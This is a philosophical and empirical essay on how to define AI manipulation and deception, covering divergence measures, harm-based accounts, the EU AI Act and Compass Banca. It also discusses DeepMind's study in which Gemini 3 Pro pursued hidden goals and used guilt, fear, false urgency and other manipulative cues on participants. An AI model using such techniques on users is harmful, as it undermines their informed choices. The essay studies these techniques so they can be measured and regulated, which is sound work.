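A text that moves the reader to 0.88 has brought her slightly closer by absolute distance but taken her further away by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence rises steeply as she nears certainty, and at 0.88 she leaves a probability of only 0.12 that the bypass will fail to reduce traffic, when on reflection she would leave 0.40. A text that pushes her too far becomes deceptive above 0.90 by absolute distance, but above about 0.85 by this divergence. The measure is also asymmetric. With p and q swapped in the formula, the divergence at 0.88 still rises, but only from about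 0.18 to 0.19, and a text that moves her to 0.86 is deceptive under the original formula but not under the swapped one. Few real cases will be this close, but a regulator who wanted a definite verdict would have to choose a measure.

Choices usually can't be placed on a scale that measures the distance between them. Suppose a man would keep his old gas boiler if nobody tried to influence him. Under semi-ideal conditions he would rank a heat pump first, the old boiler second and electric heaters third. By the simple ordinal notion that Tarsney proposes, an advertisement is manipulative if it leads him to buy electric heaters, because he would consider them worse than the boiler on reflection, but not if it leads him to buy a heat pump. The ranking doesn't show how much worse the heaters are.

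### Honest mistakes and endorsed guilt trips

Both of Tarsney's definitions count innocent errors as manipulation. If someone sincerely tells a traveller the wrong train time, and she chooses a different train than she would have chosen with the timetable in front of her, the remark is manipulative. A hallucination, which is a falsehood that a language model makes up, is also manipulative if people act on it.

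Thormann (2026) raises this objection to the definition of deception in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. In his example it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John that they should hurry to their Tuesday seminar. When he laughs, she shows him the phone and convinces him. Mary is mistaken and has not deceived anyone, but her remark fits the definition. A chatbot would also fit the definition without deceiving anyone if it told a user that there is a seahorse emoji, cited an internet forum as its source, and had internal states that represented the claim as true.

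Thormann would reserve "strategic deception" for a system with states that guide its behaviour as beliefs and desires would, even if they are not real ones. The system must, in this sense, believe a claim is false and aim to make someone accept it. He acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception, and agrees that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it. But he argues that a system that tracks its listeners' beliefs can adapt its falsehoods to them, so his narrower category better identifies the systems most likely to succeed.

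Tarsney could reply that the traveller misses her train either way. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect people from bad information. But it supports regulating misleading statements, which is how he summarises his account, not calling them all manipulative, since nobody would ordinarily say that the person who got the train time wrong had manipulated her.

Honest people can also mislead by saying something true. The reader who is unsure about the bypass might hear from an engineer about one good study, which found that a similar road made traffic worse. Her estimate falls to 0.20. All the evidence together would have taken her to 0.60, so his remark counts as deceptive. Calling it deceptive seems right if he chose the study to mislead her, but harsh if it was the only one he knew.

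The account also clears some influences that look manipulative. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty until she does X, and X is what she would have endorsed on reflection, he has not manipulated her with respect to that choice. The nurse in Barnhill's example would also be innocent, provided the patient would endorse taking the medicine. Tarsney could still object to Irving's words if they gave Tonya a false belief, such as the belief that she had wronged him, because they would then be deceptive. That reply is not available for nagging, which may leave her with no false beliefs at all. Even the exaggerated claims about exercise would be deceptive but not manipulative towards someone who would choose to exercise on reflection, although Tarsney introduced them as an example of manipulation. (Whether people can be manipulated for their own good is a problem for every definition based on harm or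 outcomes.)

### What the person would have known and wanted

Semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, so exploiting a secret may not count as manipulation. Green, the candidate in Gorin's example, hides her plan to put emissions policy first. The plan is not in any public record, so her voters might still endorse voting for her under semi-ideal conditions. If so, her speeches do not manipulate them. The same could be true of a company's chatbot that recommends a product the company's unpublished tests found dangerous. The obvious fix is to add whatever the speaker knows to the information the person sees, but Tarsney would then need an account of what an AI system knows, or of whose knowledge counts, which he had hoped to avoid.

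An influence may also shape what a person would endorse. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year might gradually come to distrust every newspaper, university and public health body. If she then saw all the public evidence about a vaccine, she would dismiss most of it. Semi-ideal conditions do not correct for this, because they do not require her to deliberate well. A new message telling her to refuse the vaccine would bring her closer to the choice she would endorse, so it would not count as manipulative. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an online forum post about how to design an AI system's motivation, expresses a similar worry about relying on human desires that are open to manipulation.

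One could instead ask what she would have endorsed a year earlier, before she met the chatbot. The message would fail that test, but people also change for good reasons. If she had spent the year learning statistics, her earlier judgments would be a poor standard for what someone tells her now. Choosing the right moment would require first deciding which changes in her were legitimate, which is close to deciding which came from manipulation.

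The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the speaker. Tarsney's baseline for choices is the one the person would otherwise have made. Suppose a customer would have bought the worst of three insurance policies from a dishonest salesman, but a chatbot steers her to the second-best while hiding the best. By this measure the chatbot has not manipulated her, because she ends up with a better policy than she would otherwise have had. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises a related concern about judging a system against how users' preferences would have shifted without it. Those shifts might have made people more polarised, so choosing them as the baseline can conceal a value judgment.

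### Testing a text on its readers

Tarsney's definitions concern what a statement *tends* to do, which depends on who receives it. Sunstein's alarming announcement about heart disease might lead most healthy readers to take precautions that they would think pointless on reflection, and most seriously ill readers to take precautions that they would endorse. It would then be manipulative if sent to the healthy readers but not if sent to the ill ones. If a system writes each message for one person, there is no obvious population in which to measure the tendency, unless one imagines sending the message to similar people or to the same person on many occasions.

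It is hard to judge the overall effect of an influence that helps some people and harms others. Suppose a leaflet reaches a hundred people who would otherwise have kept their old boilers, and who would all rank heat pumps first, their boilers second and electric heaters last. Sixty buy heat pumps, which they would endorse, and forty buy electric heaters, which they would regret. Most end up with something they would rank above their boilers, but the ranking doesn't measure how bad the heaters are, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit to the sixty outweighs the loss to the forty.

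Tarsney describes a test that would measure misleadingness directly. Evaluators would compare the beliefs or choices people have before reading a system's output, those they have after reading it, and those they endorse in the closest practical approximation to semi-ideal conditions. They would repeat this with many people and a wide range of questions and choices. If misuse is the concern, they might use prompts that ask the system to persuade people and don't discourage deception. The results could give each system a public trustworthiness score or serve as a training signal, and regulators could ban the worst systems.

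Such a test would have to account for how seeing the evidence changes people. If the same people read the text first and the full evidence afterwards, the text may affect what they endorse at the end. Evaluators could avoid this by randomly assigning people to separate groups, but then they could compare only averages. Suppose half the readers start at 0.90 and half at 0.30, and all of them would endorse their starting estimates on reflection. A text that moved everyone to 0.60 would leave the average unchanged, even though it moved every reader 0.30 away from the estimate they would endorse.

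Tarsney himself says the test is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of work. Developers and their customers can also cheaply fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), and a model that passed the test might become misleading afterwards.

He therefore proposes giving part of the job to what he calls defensive systems, which are AI systems that assess other AI systems' statements and add useful context for the reader. Developers could train them by rewarding comments whose effects on people matched the results of sustained inquiry. Evaluators would have to observe those results only once for each generation of systems. Alternatively, human evaluators could investigate a statement themselves and then score how helpful the comment on it was. He would support these systems with rules requiring AI-generated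 text to carry a record of the model that wrote it, the prompt and the full unedited output. A defensive system would still have to estimate, without observing the reader, what she would endorse, and it could easily be wrong about someone with unusual values or circumstances.

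## Whether harm belongs in the definition

Someone who sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast gives herself a false sense of urgency, which helps her get out of bed on time. Cohen counts this as manipulation. He says the same of a parent who gets a small daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that dressing faster than the parent will show she is grown up. Neither case involves obvious harm, and both targets probably benefit. If Cohen is right, manipulation does not have to harm its target.

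A defender of a harm-based definition could dismiss these as loose uses of the word, since nobody complains about them. It is harder to dismiss an influence that helps someone but that she could still resent. The debate about nudges suggests such cases exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the benefits of a nudge do not settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative. The entry also reports few, if any, defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms the target.

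### Manipulation that helps its target

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It does not specify his tactic, but suppose he tells her that her sister would never speak to her again if she went back, although he knows the sister would only be worried. Tonya stays away, and her life is better for it.

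Few people would say that Irving acted wrongly on balance. But finding another way to help her would have been morally preferable, which suggests that the manipulation was still a pro tanto wrong. The same test applies to an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. He may be right to do it, but if he could have learned the location just as quickly without manipulating her, he should have. Some philosophers would reject the test in such extreme cases. They hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that once it is defeated, no reason remains to prefer another method. That seems right about a feint in football, which nobody has reason to regret.

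The test also has a weakness. One reason to prefer honesty is that Tonya might discover the lie about her sister and stop trusting Irving when she next needs help, and a harm-based account can recognise that risk. If she never finds out and nothing bad follows, many people would still think Irving owed her something better than a lie, but the intuition is weaker, and someone could reasonably not share it.

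One reply is that Irving's tactic undermined Tonya's autonomy while she was deciding, even if it increased her autonomy overall by keeping her out of an abusive relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this reply in defense of the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. A defender of a harm-based definition could adapt it by saying that a temporary loss of control over one's decision is itself a harm. But the harm requirement would then add almost nothing to the definition, because any influence that counts as manipulation on a means-based account would automatically count as harmful, and one would need the means-based account to identify the harm.

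Another reply is that Irving did nothing wrong, even pro tanto, because he was helping Tonya keep to her own decision. This is most plausible if she had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took. Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), observes that people sometimes hand over authority in this way, as Ulysses did when he tied himself to the mast to withstand the sirens. With such a request, Tonya would have little to complain about. But it would still be natural to say that Irving manipulated her with her permission. So this reply may save a theory of why manipulation is wrong, but it doesn't save a definition that requires harm. (As with the earlier guilt trip, Tarsney's standard would also clear Irving if Tonya would endorse her choice on reflection.)

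Greenspan's opening example is less serious. Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and would rather be with his friends. He pretends to enjoy the job, and soon they are giving him small items for the chance to do it. Greenspan thinks no harm is done. The friends know what whitewashing involves. Tom misleads them about his enthusiasm, but they don't treat his opinion as a reason to paint the fence. They pick up his mood and come to value the job more.

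The friends arguably lost something, since they gave up their belongings and did Tom's work, but the bargain was still good for them if they enjoyed the afternoon more than what they would otherwise have done. Greenspan compares the complaint about objectionable manipulation to a complaint about price-fixing. People normally let others' reactions affect what they value, and a manipulator takes unfair advantage of this. Someone who buys a loaf from a price-fixing bakery may be better off with the loaf than without it, and can still complain about the price.

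A harm theorist could reply that the buyer is worse off than she would have been at a fair price. That is true, but this reply measures harm against fair dealing, so no one could use the definition without an account of fair dealing. The reply also doesn't show that Tonya was harmed, since she might have gone back to her partner if Irving had been honest.

Greenspan's account explains why some beneficial manipulation seems innocent. A teacher may hide the tedious side of a subject from beginners, and a friend may cheer someone up by steering her attention to the good parts of her life. We expect such things of teachers and friends, so in doing them they take no more power over the other person than their role allows. But good intentions don't always make it acceptable to manipulate a friend. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses attempts to make someone feel better that seem manipulative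 and objectionable, or even plainly wrong.

Treating harm as a sign of manipulation also risks counting people as manipulated because someone else disapproves of their choices. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales and marketing practices they considered manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred manipulation from consumer choices that seemed irrational to them, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not her objection is fair, anyone who applies a harm-based definition has to decide which choices are bad for the people who make them, and could mistake a purchase that reflects unusual tastes or little money for the result of manipulation.

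### Attempts that fail

Suppose Irving leaves Tonya a voicemail designed to make her feel guilty, and she deletes it without listening. The message had no effect on her, but it was still manipulative, and Irving could not defend himself by pointing out that she never heard it. A definition that requires actual harm would wrongly exclude this case.

A defender could reply that Irving only tried to manipulate Tonya, just as Klenk's car salesman only tried to manipulate the buyer who saw through him. But the defender must still explain what made the attempt manipulative. If it was manipulative because Irving aimed to harm her, the definition becomes influencer-based and wrongly excludes the case in which he manipulates her for her own good. If it was manipulative because such messages usually cause harm, the definition has the same problem as Barnhill's word "typically", because the result depends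 on how one describes the type of message.

Partial failures are harder to classify. Greenspan imagines an administrator who seeks a colleague's agreement by raising serious matters just before she has to teach, showing agitation and urgency that she picks up. She eventually catches on and starts treating these encounters as a reason to think further before agreeing, but she still absorbs some of his agitation. Greenspan thinks he has violated her autonomy, and has manipulated her to the extent that he interfered with her deliberation, even though she knows what he is doing and weighs her reasons properly.

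If that is right, manipulation can succeed without changing what anyone does. That would be a problem for the view that manipulation is a distorted choice, but not for Noggle's view, because he counts misplaced agitation as a faulty mental state. Many people would probably say instead that the administrator tried to manipulate his colleague and only annoyed her. On either description, she has a complaint about his conduct that does not depend on her having made a bad decision.

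### What makes manipulation wrong

Someone who leaves harm out of the definition can still use it to explain why manipulation is usually bad. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Sunstein gives a Kantian and a welfarist explanation. In the Kantian explanation, manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. In the welfarist explanation, manipulators substitute their own choice for that of the person whose life is at stake, though that person is likely to know more about it and the manipulator, as an outsider, probably lacks critical information.

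These explanations give different results when the outsider knows best. Irving may see more clearly than Tonya what would happen if she went back. In an earlier abstract, Sunstein describes the norm against manipulation, on welfarist grounds, as a kind of heuristic, or rule of thumb, which can give the wrong answer in a particular case. This might be such a case. A welfarist could still warn that people who manipulate someone for that person's own good often overestimate how much they know. But if Irving does know better, Tonya has a complaint about what he did on this occasion only under the Kantian explanation.

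The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2005 that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make choices, so they don't take away the ability to choose. She also argued that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by behaviour that one could fairly call manipulative.

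Defenders of the autonomy explanation can reply that false information reduces people's autonomy, even if they can still choose, because it makes their chosen ends harder to achieve. This reply works well for Othello but badly for Tonya, whose false belief about her sister helped her achieve the end she had chosen. To explain what was wrong with that lie, defenders need to say that autonomy includes control over how people reach their ends, as well as success in reaching them.

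Renzo offers an explanation of this sort. He thinks a manipulator uses a person's own capacity to act on reasons as a means to the manipulator's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that this is true even when the manipulator wants only what the target wants. In his view, the manipulator has still failed to treat the target as free to choose whether and how to pursue her goal, and has made her success his own end and imposed that end on her.

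The LSE paper *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a similar view from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who argues that people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they have a right to control how others use their bodies or property. This could explain how Irving might wrong Tonya by benefiting her. But it would apply equally if he had openly hidden her car keys, so it does not identify anything wrong with manipulation in particular.

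Manipulation may have no distinctive wrong of its own. Sophie Gibert argues that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some independent right. In the abstract of her 2023 article, which Soziopolis reproduces, she connects the wrong with autonomy only in the sense that people have rights against interference, sometimes called "autonomy rights", which are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. On her view, a critic of Irving would have to find a right that he infringed. This could be a right against being lied to, if there is one. But if he had only played on Tonya's shame, without saying anything false, it would be much less clear which right he had infringed.

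The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gibert needs to find a right for every clearly wrongful case, and that it should be one we already have reason to believe in. Otherwise she would just be inventing a right against each kind of manipulation. *Manipulation in Work and Play* objects that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people strongly disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. The paper also argues that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. A default can have exceptions, so a permissible bluff in poker would not show that there is usually nothing wrong with manipulation.

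If Gibert is right, we can infer very little about whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. A beneficial lie might be wrong because it is a lie, and the same influence without the lie might be manipulation without being wrong. If so, the pro tanto wrong in Tonya's case may have nothing to do with manipulation. The case would still count against harm-based definitions, because people would recognise what Irving did as manipulation while agreeing that it helped her.

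### Harm as one feature among several

Cohen's 2025 theory gives effects a place in the concept without making them necessary. He thinks that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, which means that a set of features governs its use although no single feature is necessary. Different instances may have different combinations of the features, much as members of a family can resemble each other without all having the same nose. The more features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case. Cohen lists ten:

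- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- a low expectation of being influenced in that situation

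Iago's conduct has nearly all the features typical of manipulation. When Irving lies to keep Tonya away from her partner, he influences her thinking, exploits her fear of losing her sister and hides what he is doing. But he acts for her sake, and the result is good for her. On Cohen's theory, this makes his conduct a less typical case than Iago's, which may explain why people hesitate to call it manipulation. Wearing a suit to an interview has even fewer of the features, partly because interviewers fully expect it.

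According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the metaphor of operating a person as if she were a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification", unites the features. He thinks people recognise manipulation by seeing an influence in this way, without first checking a list. Cohen does not mean the metaphor as an accusation, and in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) he rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. The description of his book calls manipulation a "lubricant" of social frictions, and *On Manipulation in Politics* (2025) argues that some political manipulation is not wrong, for example in mobilising people or negotiating.

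The theory handles beneficial and failed manipulation well because it does not require a bad effect, or any effect at all. It is less helpful when people disagree about a case. Suppose one observer sees Tom Sawyer as operating his friends like machines, and another sees a boy showing off. They can use the list to identify which features to discuss, but not to decide how much weight to give each one. Felicia Ackerman proposed a similar theory in 1995, in which no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Both theories may describe the ordinary word accurately, but because the word is vague, an accurate description will not settle borderline cases.

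It is also unclear whether effects belong on the list. Suppose Irving tells Tonya the same lie, with the same aim, in two versions of a story. She thrives in the first, but in the second she stays with a friend instead of her partner and breaks her leg on the friend's stairs. It would be very strange to say that Irving manipulated her more in the second version. This suggests that unlucky consequences do not make an influence more manipulative, even if they make it more regrettable. Cohen could sensibly reply that the relevant effect is leading Tonya where she does not want to go, which is equally true in both versions when Irving tells the lie. But the feature would then concern Tonya's will more than her welfare.

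An experiment on ordinary usage could help decide whether harm belongs in the definition. Researchers could write eight versions of a story about Irving and Tonya, varying whether he uses honest arguments or undeserved guilt, whether he wants to help her or himself, and whether she ends up better or worse off. A different group of people would read each version and give separate ratings of how manipulative Irving was and how wrong his conduct was. If a bad outcome made his conduct seem more wrong but no more manipulative, that would count against including harm in the concept. If it affected both ratings, the researchers would also need to know what people thought Irving had intended, because readers who learn that Tonya ended up worse off may assume he had worse intentions.

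### How the law combines the tests

Legislators cannot wait for philosophers to agree, and European law combines tests that the philosophical accounts keep apart. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans the sale or use of an AI system that meets all of the following conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
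3. **Harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The condition about technique resembles a means-based account. The other two resemble effect-based accounts, one concerned with choices and the other with interests. The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. This makes sense if a technique can have a purpose that nobody had in mind, as in Klenk's account of automated tests that select whatever works.

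A companion app that told Tonya the lie about her sister would use a deceptive technique and lead her to a decision she might not otherwise have taken. But if the lie kept her out of an abusive relationship, it would not cause significant harm, so the article would not ban it. The article is also hard to apply to failed attempts. The word "objective" suggests that an attempt to distort behaviour could be enough, but the text also refers to causing people to take a decision, and a person who ignores the app has not taken one.

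The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are meant to help authorities apply it consistently. A briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes them as currently non-binding. The eucrim summary, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists subliminal techniques and manipulative strategies that "materially distort user behavior" among the unacceptable practices, so it too pairs the technique with its effect on what people do.

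The idea of material distortion also appears in older consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans some practices outright. Others, such as misleading or aggressive ones, are unfair if they change what the average consumer decides about a transaction, as Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The purchase need not be bad for the buyer, so a shop that tricks someone into buying an excellent washing machine may still have acted unfairly. That is what one would expect if manipulation can benefit its target.

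The EU Court of Justice considered how cognitive biases fit into this test in the Compass Banca case, decided on 14 November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian company, had offered consumers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the Court called this practice "framing", although the word usually refers to a bias in the person rather than something a company does. The same ambiguity in the word "means" arose with the surgeon's survival rate.

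According to IPPT's case summary, *CJEU*, the ruling held that courts may consider how cognitive biases influence the average consumer, but that the risk of a bias does not necessarily mean a practice materially distorts behaviour. Offering the two products together is not unfair or aggressive in all circumstances. It also does not amount to pressure in itself, even if it is likely to create a framing bias and the customer gets no cooling-off period. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain that the influence of a bias is not enough unless it is "duly established" that the average consumer's behaviour was materially distorted in the particular situation.

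A critic who thinks exploiting a bias is enough for manipulation could accept this ruling as law and still say that Compass Banca's customers had a complaint, because the Court was not defining manipulation. It also considered an average consumer, but whether a particular borrower was manipulated depends on what happened to her. A practice that leaves the average consumer's decision unchanged may still change the decision of someone who is tired, worried about money or unusually prone to the bias.

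Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that there is a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a legal right would raise hard questions because any definition risks being vague or covering too much. He would therefore begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He thinks some manipulators are in effect thieves, and his examples include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that the worst cases may not count as fraud or deception, which suggests that existing laws against lying would not catch all of them.

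His legal right would begin with cases where people lose something, but his moral right also covers cases where they don't. Someone who manipulated a friend into going to the dentist could violate the moral right without doing anything like theft.

### Whether a legal threshold is evidence about the definition

The harm condition in the AI Act does not show that manipulation is defined by harm. Legislators thought carefully about manipulation and decided to ban it only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but there are good reasons to limit a ban in this way whatever manipulation is. Investigators have limited time, mistaken accusations do damage, and a ban on every manipulative sentence would cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. Similarly, in many places a false statement under oath is perjury only if it matters to the case, but a witness who lies about something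 irrelevant has still lied.

If anything, the article's wording suggests the opposite. It lists manipulative techniques and significant harm as separate conditions. If a technique had to be harmful to be manipulative, the harm condition would add only that the harm must be significant. The harm can also fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour the system distorts. A system that manipulated a man into cheating his sister could meet the condition even if he made a profit, so the condition does not require the manipulation to be bad for its target. The wording is not conclusive, because drafters sometimes repeat themselves to close loopholes.

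The laws would also give conflicting evidence about whether manipulation requires harm. The AI Act requires significant harm, while the consumer directive's general test does not. It is implausible that harm is part of manipulation when an AI system does it but not when a shop assistant does. The difference is easier to explain by the laws' purposes. The directive protects people's ability to make their own purchasing decisions, and it would fail to do so if a company could excuse a trick by showing that the customer liked the product.

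Legal decisions may still tell us something about manipulation. Judges see many more real disputes than philosophers do, and if they repeatedly could not explain their verdicts without mentioning loss, that would be a reason to take harm more seriously as part of the definition. But the verdicts would have to be about whether someone manipulated another person, not whether a practice was unfair, aggressive or bad enough to ban.

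A regulator can also reasonably include harm in a statute's definition of manipulation, since the definition is meant to identify what the state should prevent. Such a definition is a decision about how to use a word, and critics should judge it by how well it serves that purpose. It does not settle whether influence outside the definition is manipulative. A company that checks its chatbot against Article 5(1)(a) can find out whether the chatbot is likely to be illegal under that article, but a chatbot that passes could still manipulate people in ways that cause them no significant harm.

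## What experiments show about manipulative techniques and their effects

The choice between a means-based and an effect-based account would matter little in practice if manipulative techniques always moved people away from choices they would endorse and honest techniques never did. Both accounts would then condemn the same messages, though for different reasons. A developer could search a system's output for guilt trips and scare stories and be fairly confident about what the system was doing to its users. Researchers can now study whether techniques and effects go together this closely by using AI systems, which can hold thousands of conversations under the researchers' instructions.

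### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from persuasion by AI. Process harm comes from how a system influences someone, when it exploits her biases or gets around her ability to decide rationally. Outcome harm comes from what she believes or does as a result. A system that gives someone good arguments for a healthier diet does no process harm, but it causes outcome harm if she develops an eating disorder as a result. Barnhill's flirtatious nurse would cause process harm but no outcome harm.

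El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Encouraging users to count calories may help one reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. They also predict that process harm is likely to lead to outcome harm, because people whose biases a system has exploited are less able to make a well-informed choice. If they are right, a developer could prevent many harmful outcomes by addressing only the techniques.

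### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured manipulative techniques and their effects separately. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the question might be whether local police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, participants divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two fictitious supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that often left people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They then learned more about the question under one of three conditions:

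- Under explicit steering, they talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- Under non-explicit steering, Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- In the control condition, they read a set of flip cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI system.

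Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

As a proxy for process harm, Akbulut and colleagues used manipulative cues, which are recognisable techniques in a text that evaluators count as signs of manipulation. They looked for eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, making a person doubt her environment (including the news media), making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Their proxy for outcome harm was a change in belief or behaviour. Participants counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured, and as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint.

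Telling Gemini to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of cues in the policy conversations. Under explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of its responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The effects on participants differed much less. Among people who started out opposed to the side they were about to hear, 31 per cent changed sides after reading the flip cards, 46 per cent after talking to Gemini under non-explicit steering, and about 49 per cent under explicit steering. The difference of about 3 percentage points between the two kinds of steering could easily be chance.

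The table compares each kind of conversation against the flip cards. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of an outcome were higher for people who talked to Gemini than for those who read the cards. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Domain | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened view | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
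| Policy | Changed sides | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened view | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Changed sides | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
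| Finance | Invested bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened view | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Changed sides | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. In health it did little better than the cards, and under non-explicit steering it was worse at strengthening people's views. One reason may be that the health cards were unusually persuasive, since the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. An odds ratio near 1 therefore means that Gemini had about as much influence as a set of one-sided cards, not that it had none.

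The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. These comparisons combine the experimental conditions, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus rather than how strongly AI affects them. The policy questions also differed, covering topics such as farm subsidies in India and high-speed rail in Britain.

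Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. The policy results support this, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the extra cues. The evidence from the other domains is weaker because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect than non-explicit steering in three of the twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. In health, 55 per cent changed sides under explicit steering and 41 per cent under non-explicit steering. Manipulative cues may have caused that difference, but participants also rated the explicitly steered health chatbot as more knowledgeable and more helpful, so it may just have been better at conversation.

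### What the cues and belief changes measure

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and instilling doubt about the person's environment were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations do not establish that guilt trips backfire, because the researchers did not assign the cues at random, and a participant's resistance may have affected which cues Gemini used. Irving turns to guilt only after giving Tonya reasons has failed, and Gemini may likewise have turned to it with people who were not going to change their minds anyway. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for their number, so some may be due to chance.

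Another language model, acting as a judge, counted the cues. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57 per cent of the time on harder cases, each labelled by two people. Experts also labelled a small sample of the harder cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and slightly below zero with laypeople.

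The cues are hard to count partly because of how they are defined. An appeal to fear has to stir up "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating or inventing a danger, and maligning includes laying blame unfairly. To apply these definitions, a judge has to decide how much fear facial recognition deserves, or who is to blame for a problem. Noggle's theory raises the same questions about standards, and a judge cannot answer them from the wording of a response.

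A more basic limitation is that the outcome measure does not show whether participants moved closer to the views they would endorse after reflection, which is Tarsney's standard. Suppose Gemini moves a participant's support for facial recognition from 40 to 75. This brings her closer to the view she would endorse if that view is 80, but takes her much further away if it is 20, and the recorded change is the same in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion may have caused some of the change. Their definition of outcome harm also requires the change to be bad for the person, which they did not measure.

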